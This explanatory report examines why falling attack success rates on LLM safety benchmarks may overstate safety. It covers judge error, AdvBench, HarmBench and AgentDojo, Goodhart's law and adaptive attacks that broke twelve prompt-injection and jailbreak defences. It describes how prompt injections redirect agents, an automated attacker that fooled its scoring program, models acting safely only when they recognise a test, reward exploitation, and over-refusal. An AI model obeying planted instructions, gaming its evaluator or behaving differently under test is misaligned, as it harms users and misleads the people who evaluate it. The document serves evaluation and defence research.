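# When better safety benchmark scores do not mean safer AI systems

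## What a safety score measures

A safety benchmark is a standard set of test items for measuring how often an AI system does things its developer meant to rule out. This report covers large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. Some of what they could write is dangerous, such as working malware or help with a weapon, so developers train them to refuse certain requests and often add filters that screen requests and responses. A benchmark score measures how well these safeguards have worked. Researchers use the scores to argue that a new defence is better than an old one, and developers change their models when the scores are poor.

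The usual safety score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the system gives the unsafe result. A lower rate counts as safer. Calculating it involves many decisions.

### From a list of requests to a percentage

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot will help with crime. She starts with 100 harmful requests, such as one for a program that secretly records what someone types. She can send each request as it is, or first apply an attack, which means changing the request in a way that might get the model to comply. A judge, which may be a person or another program, then reads each request and response and decides whether the response counts as unsafe. If the judge marks 10 of the 100 responses unsafe, the attack success rate (ASR) is 10%.

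Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set this out formally. Write P₁ to Pₙ for the requests, τ for the attack, L for the system, and J for the judge, which returns 1 for unsafe and 0 otherwise. For one attempt per request,

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J( L(τ(Pᵢ)) ; Pᵢ ).

The judge compares the response with the original request Pᵢ, not the altered one, because what matters is whether the attacker got what they wanted. When there is no attack, τ leaves the request unchanged.

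A safety score depends heavily on whether the tester attacks the system. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, grades systems with and without attacks and calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". In its trial of 39 publicly available systems, none scored better under attack.

The number of tries also affects the score, and papers are often vague about it. Some testers take one response per request. Others take many and count the request as a success if any response is unsafe. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1% and K at 392 (the number of responses per request in one study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined), that chance is 98%. They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta with a reputation for caution. An earlier evaluation had measured its ASR at 31% on 160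 plain requests, with one response each. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses per request, still with no attack, and got 83%. They used a different judge and different sampling settings, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but it's hard to believe that the judge explains most of the gap.

Judges make mistakes. The crudest ones search the response for set phrases, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that with such judges, changing the maximum response length could shift the ASR by up to 30%. Better judges are language models that apply written criteria, but they also make mistakes. If a judge flags a share t of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, a system whose true rate is α will on average show an ASR of tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, and a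 judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. On one system the judge wrongly flags more responses than it misses, which gives an ASR of 60%. On the other it misses more than it wrongly flags, which gives 46%.

By the same formula, judge errors are more worrying when few responses are unsafe, as most developers want. Suppose a pretty good judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If 1% of a system's responses are unsafe, the judge will flag about 3%, and roughly two thirds of those will be safe.

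A model can also get a perfect score by refusing every request. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and testers measure it with separate lists of requests that look harmful but aren't. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) cites a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops. A fall in attack success rate (ASR) means much less if the model has also started refusing harmless questions like this one.

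### Who attacks, and with what

Two kinds of attack come up throughout this literature. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, and the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, and one message contains an instruction to forward her security codes to a stranger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that the victim is often the user. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, because it also recognises a "direct" kind in which the user overrides the developer's instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" only for the third-party kind, which is more convenient.

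A model should refuse a jailbreak, but when it encounters a prompt injection it should ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's innocent task. A model that responds to the injection by refusing to do anything has also failed its user.

Tests also differ in whether the attack can change. A static test is a fixed list of prompts or attacks that doesn't change in response to the system's answers. Static tests are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and they put every system through the same thing. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries something against a particular defence, looks at the result, and revises the attack. Nasr and colleagues note that many evaluations of defences reuse old collections of attack prompts, which worked on some earlier model when they were published. A developer who has seen such a collection can prepare for it.

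Interpreting a safety score requires knowing who has seen the test and how its results were used. An in-house benchmark is one that a developer builds, holds and scores itself. A public benchmark is available to everyone, including the people whose models it measures. A held-out test is one whose items and results played no part in training, tuning or choosing the system. A private test is not necessarily held-out. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that does best on its secret in-house test, the test helped choose the system. The general worry, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A public test could in principle be held-out if the developer kept its items away from the model and ignored the scores, but an outsider would have a hard time checking this.

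For each language in its AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts and keeps another 12,000 private to protect the official test. This doesn't fully protect the results, since a developer who gets a disappointing official grade can still adjust the next model.

### AdvBench, HarmBench and AgentDojo

NIST lists all three among the publicly available benchmarks for attacks on AI models, and much of the evidence on both sides of the argument comes from them.

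AdvBench is the oldest, from July 2023. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it to test an automated method of producing jailbreaks. The relevant part is a list of harmful instructions, written as blunt one-line demands. The paper gives their number as 500, while Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, count 520 items in the dataset. An attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the task.

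The 2023 researchers assumed that most models would refuse these requests when asked directly, and their baseline supports this. With no attack, GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests they tested, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and two versions of Claude with none. They built the list to measure how much an attack increased compliance. Results without an attack have changed little since then. Golchin and Wetter report a mean ASR of 3.86% across ten more recent models. A developer who reports a very low ASR on AdvBench with no attack today is therefore using the list for something other than its original purpose, and the result is mostly one that good models already achieved three years ago.

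HarmBench followed in February 2024 and was designed to make attacks and defences comparable. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, with so little overlap that nobody could tell which attack or defence was better. They wrote 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, across areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. They also fixed how attacks produce test cases, how long the model's response may be, and which classifier judges it. The classifier counts a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour as a successful attack even if the result would not work, as with buggy malware, so that a model isn't scored as safe just because it lacks skill.

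Some HarmBench requests come with supporting material that makes them specific. To test whether this mattered, one of the researchers took 20 random requests from each of several sets and spent ten minutes searching Google for an answer to each. Half of the AdvBench sample could be answered this way, compared with none of the HarmBench requests that came with supporting material. This was a small check by one person, but it suggests that a "successful attack" on AdvBench often produces only information that a search engine would also provide.

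HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test behaviours. All 510 are public, so the rule depends on developers following it voluntarily. The first large comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on all of them.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, June 2024) tests agents, meaning language models that can take actions through software tools, against prompt injection, in which an outsider tampers with text the agent reads. It has four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has ordinary user tasks (97 altogether) and goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the wrong account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting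 gives 629 security cases.

AgentDojo uses ordinary code, not a language model, to inspect the simulated world after a run and check whether, for instance, money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this because a planted instruction good enough to fool the agent might also fool a model acting as judge. They report how often the attacker's goal is met (the attack success rate, or ASR) and how often the agent completes the user's task, and the second figure is important for interpreting the first. In their original runs, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to carry it out. A low ASR on AgentDojo can therefore mean either that an agent resists manipulation or that it is not very capable.

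Debenedetti and colleagues said that a static benchmark would be of limited use here, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks and defences. It can still serve as a static test if a researcher runs only the attacks that come with it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses AgentDojo to compare 13 models from six providers.

### From 10% to 1%

Suppose a developer announces that its old model had an ASR of 10% on a test like these and its new model 1%. What can we conclude about an attacker who is not limited to what the test covers?

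The drop is probably not due to chance. Beyer and colleagues rightly complain that common jailbreak sets hold only 100 to 500 prompts and that papers rarely report their margins of error. At 75 successes out of 150, for example, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 58%. But a fall from 10% to 1% is large enough to stand out even on 100 requests, where the interval is roughly 5% to 18% for the old model and roughly 0% to 5% for the new one. If the testers kept the requests, the judge and the number of tries the same, the new model very likely does better on requests of this sort, delivered in this way.

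An attacker outside the test can word requests however he likes and keep trying for a week. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could do. A 1% attack success rate, measured with one try per request, could also describe quite different situations. Every request might have a 1% chance of getting through on each try, in which case 69 independent tries give the attacker even odds on any request he cares about. Or one request in a hundred might always get through and the other 99 never do, in which case repeating a request doesn't help him.

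Researchers have three main views on whether a better safety score means a safer system. Some hold that only attacks adapted to the particular defence can show this. Nasr and colleagues used such attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them with an attack success rate above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Others think the test may measure the wrong thing, such as a model's sensitivity to alarming words. When Golchin and Wetter reworded AdvBench requests to remove such language but keep the intent, the attack success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. A third view is that the gain is real but takes harder tests to track. For one such test, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated what a reliable jailbreak of each of four leading models would cost an attacker, and found a spread of more than a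 hundredfold.

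## How optimising for a benchmark weakens what it shows

When a developer uses a test's results to decide what to build, the score tends to overstate how safe the system is. This can happen without cheating, even if the developer's staff have never read a test prompt. How much the score overstates safety depends mostly on how the results influence the system.

### Routes from the test to the system

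Training on a benchmark's prompts is the most direct way to weaken what it shows. A developer might put the prompts or paraphrases of them into the training data, or collect web pages that discuss them. The model can then learn to refuse those requests without getting any better at recognising danger. The effect is easier to measure in school mathematics than in safety, because the answers are easy to mark. The data company Scale AI wrote new problems to match a popular public set called GSM8K and tested models on both. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, reports that some leading models did about equally well on the two sets, while some versions of Phi and Mistral did clearly worse on the new one. Exposure to a test therefore probably inflates some scores a lot and others hardly at all, and an outsider can't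 tell from the score which has happened.

Setting a filter's threshold leaves much less room for overfitting, because the developer tunes only one number. Suppose a filter gives every request a danger rating, and the developer sets the cut-off just low enough to block all 100 attacks in a test. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is 0%. A new attack of exactly the same kind gets through only if its rating is lower than those of all 100 test attacks, which has a 1 in 101 chance of happening. But an attack of a different kind could have any rating, and the test doesn't show how many of those would get through.

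Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and release the one that scores best. Researchers try several defences and publish one that scores well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a case at Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The site let a few favoured companies test several versions privately and submit only the score they preferred, and Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered several private versions on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even if the versions were identical. Arena votes measure what users like, not safety, but picking the best of several scores inflates safety results in the same way.

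### Choosing among 20 equally safe checkpoints

A constructed example shows how large this effect can be. A developer has 20 checkpoints, every one with a true ASR of 10%, and she tests each on 200 prompts. By chance, some checkpoints will fail on more than 20 prompts and some on fewer. The standard error, which is the typical size of these chance differences, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the best-looking checkpoint will score about 10 − 1.87 × 2.1, or 6%. The developer announces that careful selection cut the ASR from 10% to 6%. Nothing has improved, and on 200 fresh prompts the winner will on average score 10% again.

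Comparing more checkpoints makes the problem worse, and the best score among 100 would be about 5%. Using more prompts reduces the problem, and with 20 checkpoints and 2,000 prompts the best score would be nearly 9%. The example exaggerates the effect by treating the checkpoints' errors as independent. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same prompts, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best score would be about 7%.

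Real checkpoints also differ in how safe they are, so the gain from selection is usually part real and part luck. Suppose the true rates vary around 10% with a spread of 2.1 points, the same as the standard error. The winner will now score about 4.4% but have a true rate of about 7.2%, so half of the apparent gain is real.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers optimising for a benchmark and several other cases that behave quite differently. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers start to rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

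Choosing a checkpoint that scored well partly by luck is an example of regressional Goodhart. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects on its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is the easiest form to correct, since the developer above only has to retest the checkpoint she chose on fresh prompts.

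In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Something similar can happen with a safety judge that catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. When a model gives unsafe responses 30% of the time, about 95% of the flagged responses are unsafe, so training the model to produce fewer flagged responses makes it safer. Once the true rate falls to 1%, most of the flags are false alarms. Training the model to lower the flagged rate further mostly teaches it to avoid harmless features that trigger false alarms.

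Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers are often long, so a program that learns to rate answers may reward length, leading to longer answers that are no better. In safety testing, models often begin refusals with an apology. If a developer trains a model to apologise first, and the judge searches for apologetic phrases, the attack success rate (ASR) will fall even if the rest of the response is harmful.

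Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. One version is the cobra effect, named after the possibly invented story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. If a government bought only chatbots with an ASR below 1% on a public list of attacks, vendors would have a reason to block those attacks and do little else. An attacker can also use a public list to see what the developer prepared for, then try something else. In principle, the model could be the adversary, by behaving well only when it recognises a test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its own models too weak for such strategies but expected that later ones might not be. Researchers have since studied this behaviour in more capable models, though Ulurmak and Kurban warn that these controlled experiments don't show how common it is in ordinary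 use.

These four forms often occur together, and a disappointing result rarely shows which one caused it. If a jailbreak works on a model with an excellent score, any of them could be the cause, or the test may never have covered that attack. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat the four forms as possible explanations, each of which needs evidence about how the selection or training worked.

### When more optimisation does harm

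The developer with 20 identical checkpoints wasted some effort but did no damage, since the one she chose was as safe as the rest. Could choosing harder by score ever produce a less safe system? El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that it can, under certain conditions. They write

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure (here, the share of attacks that a system resists), G is what the developer really wants, and ξ is the gap between them. Imagine a large collection of candidate systems. The developer keeps only those with M above some bar, and then raises the bar. What happens to G among the survivors depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly very large gaps become rare. Under a normal distribution they become rare extremely fast. Under a power law they don't, and a gap ten times larger might be only a thousand times less likely.

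The tail of the gap's distribution matters because it determines how far candidates overshoot the bar. A bad candidate needs a larger gap than a good one to clear it. If gaps follow a normal distribution, bad candidates tend to clear the bar by less than good ones, so a higher score still points to a better system. If gaps follow an exponential distribution, good and bad candidates overshoot by the same amount on average, and the score carries no information about G among those that clear the bar. Under a power law, bad candidates overshoot by more on average, so among those that clear the bar, a higher score points to a worse system. Suppose G runs from 0 to 1, the bar is at 3, and the probability density of the gap falls off as the fifth power of its size. A candidate with G = 0.9 needs a gap of at least 2.1 and, if it clears the bar, overshoots by 0.7 on average. A candidate with G = 0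 needs a gap of at least 3 and overshoots by 1 on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. If the gaps are exponentially distributed and the goal is bounded, the weak law holds, and G rises for a while and then levels off. If the gaps are normally distributed, the weak law is very mild, and G keeps rising while its correlation with M slowly fades. If the gaps follow a power law and the goal is bounded, the strong law holds, and G rises and then falls until the developer is no better off than if she had picked a system at random. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. M remains an excellent guide if the goal's tail is sufficiently thicker than that of the gaps.

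El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for when selection starts to do harm if the gap is heavy-tailed. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, keeping fewer than about the top half may already be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no safety benchmark is likely to have. But in one of their calculations, where both the goal and the gap followed power laws, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million.

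Most of these results assume that the gap is independent of the goal, which is doubtful for safety tests. A developer with limited time who trains on the test items and neglects everything else will get a large gap because the system is poor elsewhere. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption and work through two cases. When the goal and the gap are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the gap, dependence changes little. The correlation between the measure M and the goal G still fades, but G keeps growing, an outcome they call benign. In the other case, the gap has a power-law tail and large gaps occur with low values of the goal. Optimisation then drives the goal down to its minimum, the only outcome they call strong.

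Oddly, a lighter tail makes things worse in that second case. If the gap's probability density falls off as the third power of its size, raising an already high threshold tenfold cuts the expected value of the goal about a hundredfold. If it falls off as the fifth power, the cut is about ten-thousandfold. A developer therefore can't rule out harm just by knowing that large gaps are rare.

The chance errors that come from testing safety with a few hundred prompts have light tails, so ordinary selection among checkpoints should waste effort without making anything less safe. Harm would require a different kind of gap between benchmark score and actual safety. No system can resist more than 100% of attacks, but there's no such limit on how badly one can fail in use. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a similar situation, in which test results stay within bounds but a few of the candidate systems are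 disastrously bad. A very large gap is then a disaster that the test missed. They call this part of their argument somewhat speculative because their theorems don't cover it.

In another simulation, the world reacts to the system. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes shift with what he has already seen, and the test underestimates how much they shift. Across 100,000 candidate programs, the test score had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, but the program with the best test score achieved a true satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best one available. A fixed list of attacks similarly leaves out how attackers react to what developers release, though a toy simulation can't show how much this matters.

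Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much bolder conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, that the strong version of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and developers therefore need a limit on optimisation. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can work out the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, or find the point at which further optimisation turns harmful. They add that the gap can grow along every dimension the measure leaves out. This is a fair reason for caution about training objectives, but it's less convincing for benchmarks, because a tester can estimate part of the gap by trying different attacks on the same system.

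### Benchmarks and reward models

Ulurmak and Kurban also connect benchmarks to research on training. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a response. The chatbot learns to get high predicted ratings, sometimes with responses that people wouldn't actually rate highly. They argue that benchmark scores go wrong in a similar way, because both measures stand in for something harder to measure, and optimising for either can raise it without improving what it stands for. They cite a test of whether a model exploits flaws in the way a task is scored. The rate of exploitation was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

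They avoid claiming that the two failures have a single cause. They point out that picking a checkpoint is different from training on a reward, and that a fixed benchmark is not in itself a training objective. The difference is large in practice. Picking the best of 20 identical checkpoints moved the score by less than two standard errors, whereas training can repeatedly adjust billions of a model's internal settings in whatever direction raises the reward.

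Ulurmak and Kurban would require an experiment to show that optimisation spoiled a benchmark. It would deliberately vary the optimisation and track both the score and a separate measure of the goal. They count a score that changes with the wording of the prompts as only a symptom, and a link between such symptoms and repeated selection as only an association. They acknowledge that their comparison of ten leading models shows at most an association, and 13 of its 70 basic figures are estimates. It is reasonable to hypothesise that benchmarks and reward models fail in the same way, but their survey does little to test this.

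### Three parts of a shortfall

Optimisation is only one reason a system may do worse against real attackers than its score suggests. Here is another constructed example, with one system and four tests.

| Test | ASR | Increase | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts the developer tuned on | 2% | | |
| Fresh prompts of the same kind | 5% | 3 points | Overfitting to the benchmark |
| Prompts of another kind | 20% | 15 points | Distribution shift |
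| Adaptive attack | 60% | 40 points | The attacker's response |

Overfitting to a benchmark means improvement on the test's own items that doesn't carry over to new items of the same kind. Here it accounts for only 3 of the 58 points. Distribution shift means that the inputs met in use differ in kind from those tested. It could have lowered the score by 15 points even if the developer had never looked at the test. The remaining 40 points are lost because the attacker studies this particular defence and revises the attack to suit. A developer could detect the overfitting with new prompts and might reduce the effect of the shift with broader training, but neither would help much against an attacker who adapts to whatever she does.

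In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested image-recognition models on new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled pictures that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build the new versions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If later models had overfitted, owing their scores to tuning on the old pictures, they should have gained less on the new ones. Instead, each point of progress on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could almost recover the original ImageNet accuracies by using only the easiest ones.

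This is good evidence that years of work on one public benchmark can produce real progress. But no attacker was changing the pictures in response, and today's language models learn from web text that may include the test itself. The results on school mathematics suggest that overfitting now varies a lot between models.

Most published comparisons of attacks and defences can't separate the effects of overfitting, distribution shift and the attacker's response. They tend to give two figures, a defence's original ASR on a static test and its later ASR under adaptive attack. The difference is the static-to-adaptive gap, 58 points in the example, and it includes all three effects. Nasr and colleagues' results from retesting 12 defences are of this kind.

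The two figures often differ in other ways too. If the two teams allowed different numbers of tries per request, part of the gap comes from that difference rather than from how the attacker adapted. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

Overfitting is hard to measure, even for a team that sets out to do so. The team would need fresh prompts of the same kind, and Recht and colleagues found it "astonishingly hard" to match an existing test. The choice of prompts can also distort the comparison, since prompts picked because an older model failed on them will make its successor look better by comparison. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 5%, the team would need roughly 600 prompts in each set, more than the common jailbreak sets contain. It would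 also need to know how the developer used the original test. Some methods can detect test items in a model's training data, but Ulurmak and Kurban stress that a negative result rules out only the kinds of exposure that the method can detect.

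## The case that only attacks adapted to the defence count as evidence

Security researchers usually judge a defence by the worst input an informed attacker can find. Suppose a chatbot resists 999 of the 1,000 jailbreaks on a list. Its attack success rate (ASR) is only 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the one jailbreak that works will use it every time.

Take P₁ to Pₙ as the requests, L as the system and J as the judge. The worst-case rate is then

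worst-case ASR = (1/n) × Σ max J( L(τ(Pᵢ)) ; Pᵢ ),

where the maximum runs over every attack τ that the attacker could carry out. He can pick a different attack for each request. If two attacks each work on a different half of the requests, both have an ASR of 50%, yet someone who knows both will always succeed.

No tester can try every attack, so a measured attack success rate is only a lower bound on the worst case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack proves a defence can fail, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They conclude that anyone proposing a defence must at least try an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works.

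The assumption that attackers know the design comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that the security of a military cipher system shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Attackers can read the same papers as everyone else and experiment on the finished product.

Tests with old attacks are especially weak evidence because a known attack is easy to block. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give the informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, a filter that blocked the exact prompts in AdvBench would get a perfect score on AdvBench but would not stop anyone who rephrased them. Tramèr and colleagues would therefore use old attacks only as a sanity check, including those that other researchers had adapted to an earlier defence.

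### Broken defences in image classification

Much of the support for this view comes from research on programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the program mislabels it. From about 2014, researchers proposed one defence after another, and other researchers kept breaking them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting altered pictures. Two of these used a network trained to recognise alterations. On handwritten digits, both detectors caught about 98% of attacks by someone unaware of them. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade these detectors, every attack succeeded, with alterations only about 10% larger.

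Another detector, which added randomness to the network, was harder to beat. It still caught 60% of the pictures altered by their first adapted attack. They then redesigned the attack and succeeded 98% of the time. On colour photographs this took alterations about five times larger than usual, though still invisible, and they called the detector the only defence of the ten that was "not completely broken". A tester who had stopped after the first adapted attack would have reported that the defence worked fairly well.

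A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following the gradient, a calculation that shows which small changes to a picture would most increase the program's error. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient useless, often without their developers intending it. The adversarial examples still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them using attacks that could cope with a bad gradient. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. One defence's developers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, the defence's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

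Researchers responded to the criticism by testing more defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defences, almost all of which had passed such a test, and weakened every one. Against these attacks, most were no better than having no defence. Developers had often tested their defence by reusing, with little change, an attack that had beaten an earlier one.

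For one of the 13 defences, Tramèr and colleagues thought the developers "seemed to have done everything right", but the developers' own adaptive attack had a subtle flaw in the quantity it maximised. A better attack cut the accuracy of one version of the defence from 30% to 11%, and that of another from 55% to 37%. Readers therefore need to consider how good an attack was, as well as whether it was adaptive.

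Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They compared their own attacks with AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, on four of the defences. Against two of these, their attacks succeeded completely and AutoAttack succeeded only partially.

### Training against attacks that keep changing

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on itself, did survive this scrutiny in one form. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that training against a strong enough attack would protect a model from a wide range of others. The method looks for the model settings θ that solve

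min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ].

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the picture no larger than an agreed size. The loss measures how wrong the model f_θ is. At each training step, the computer searches for the change that most increases the current model's loss, then adjusts the model to label the changed picture correctly. The adjusted model has different weaknesses, so the next step needs a new search.

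Athalye and colleagues couldn't weaken this defence beyond what its developers had already reported. Under attack, the model still labelled 47% of a standard set of small colour pictures correctly, whereas accuracy fell to zero with several rival defences. Although 47% is poor by ordinary standards, the defence did provide real protection.

The search for attacks has to be strong and take place during training. In a related defence, the developers generated attacks in advance on an earlier model and used only quick one-step attacks while training the final one. That model's accuracy was about 16% for alterations of half the usual size, compared with over 70% for the full method. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) likewise notes that training with a one-step attack wasn't enough against a stronger one. A model can learn to resist a fixed set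 of attacks by exploiting their quirks, which is harder when the attack changes whenever the model does.

Athalye and colleagues note that even the full method gives little protection against kinds of alteration not used in training, and that it was difficult to apply to large collections of pictures.

### Twelve language model defences

Nicholas Carlini helped write all three of these studies. In October 2025 he and Florian Tramèr joined researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions to test whether language model defences had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al.) criticises researchers for forgetting the earlier lessons. Even developers who tested their defences with more than old prompts usually ran standard attack programs with little computing power and did not adapt them to the defence.

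The 12 chosen defences fall into four types. Three add instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside text. Another three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are separate detectors that screen text for signs of an attack. The last two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a hidden test question that a hijacked model would fail to answer.

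They also used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, as in the work on images, and they used it against only one defence. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to produce attacks that scored well. The third kept a pool of candidate attacks and had a language model repeatedly revise the promising ones. All three automated methods propose an attack, score the result, keep what works and try again. The fourth kind was human. Over 500 people entered an online competition, with $20,000 in prizes, to attack AI agents by prompt injection.

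Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because their automated attacker sometimes learned to fool the scoring program instead of the defence.

For the defences tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, the paper reports results from both its own adaptive search and a static attack template that comes with the benchmark. The table also gives the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

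| Defence | Base model | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI (detector) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 39% |
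| Model Armor (detector) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign (trained on attacks) | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 73% |

MetaSecAlign's attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from the 2% its developers had originally reported to 96%. PIGuard held up best among the defences in the table, but it reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

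Other defences did no better on other benchmarks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, on every HarmBench request tested. Its success rate was 98% against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. StruQ, another defence based on training, failed in every case tested.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to weak forms of adversarial training in image research, where models learned to resist only a fixed set of attacks. That explanation is probably right for MetaSecAlign and the two similar defences. But Data Sentinel's detector, which uses a hidden test question, was trained with a min-max objective and failed as well. A min-max objective doesn't help much if the search for attacks during training is weak, and nobody has found a search method for text that is as reliable as following gradients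 is for images.

The human participants did better than the automated search. On 29 combinations of defence, model and task that both attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one person succeeded on all of them. Participants didn't know whether a defence was present and had to learn from the agent's reactions.

This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the search had one run per case, while hundreds of people may have worked on the same one. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The results suggest that the best attackers were still people, at least in 2025, but not that a typical person beats the search.

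### How far the results go

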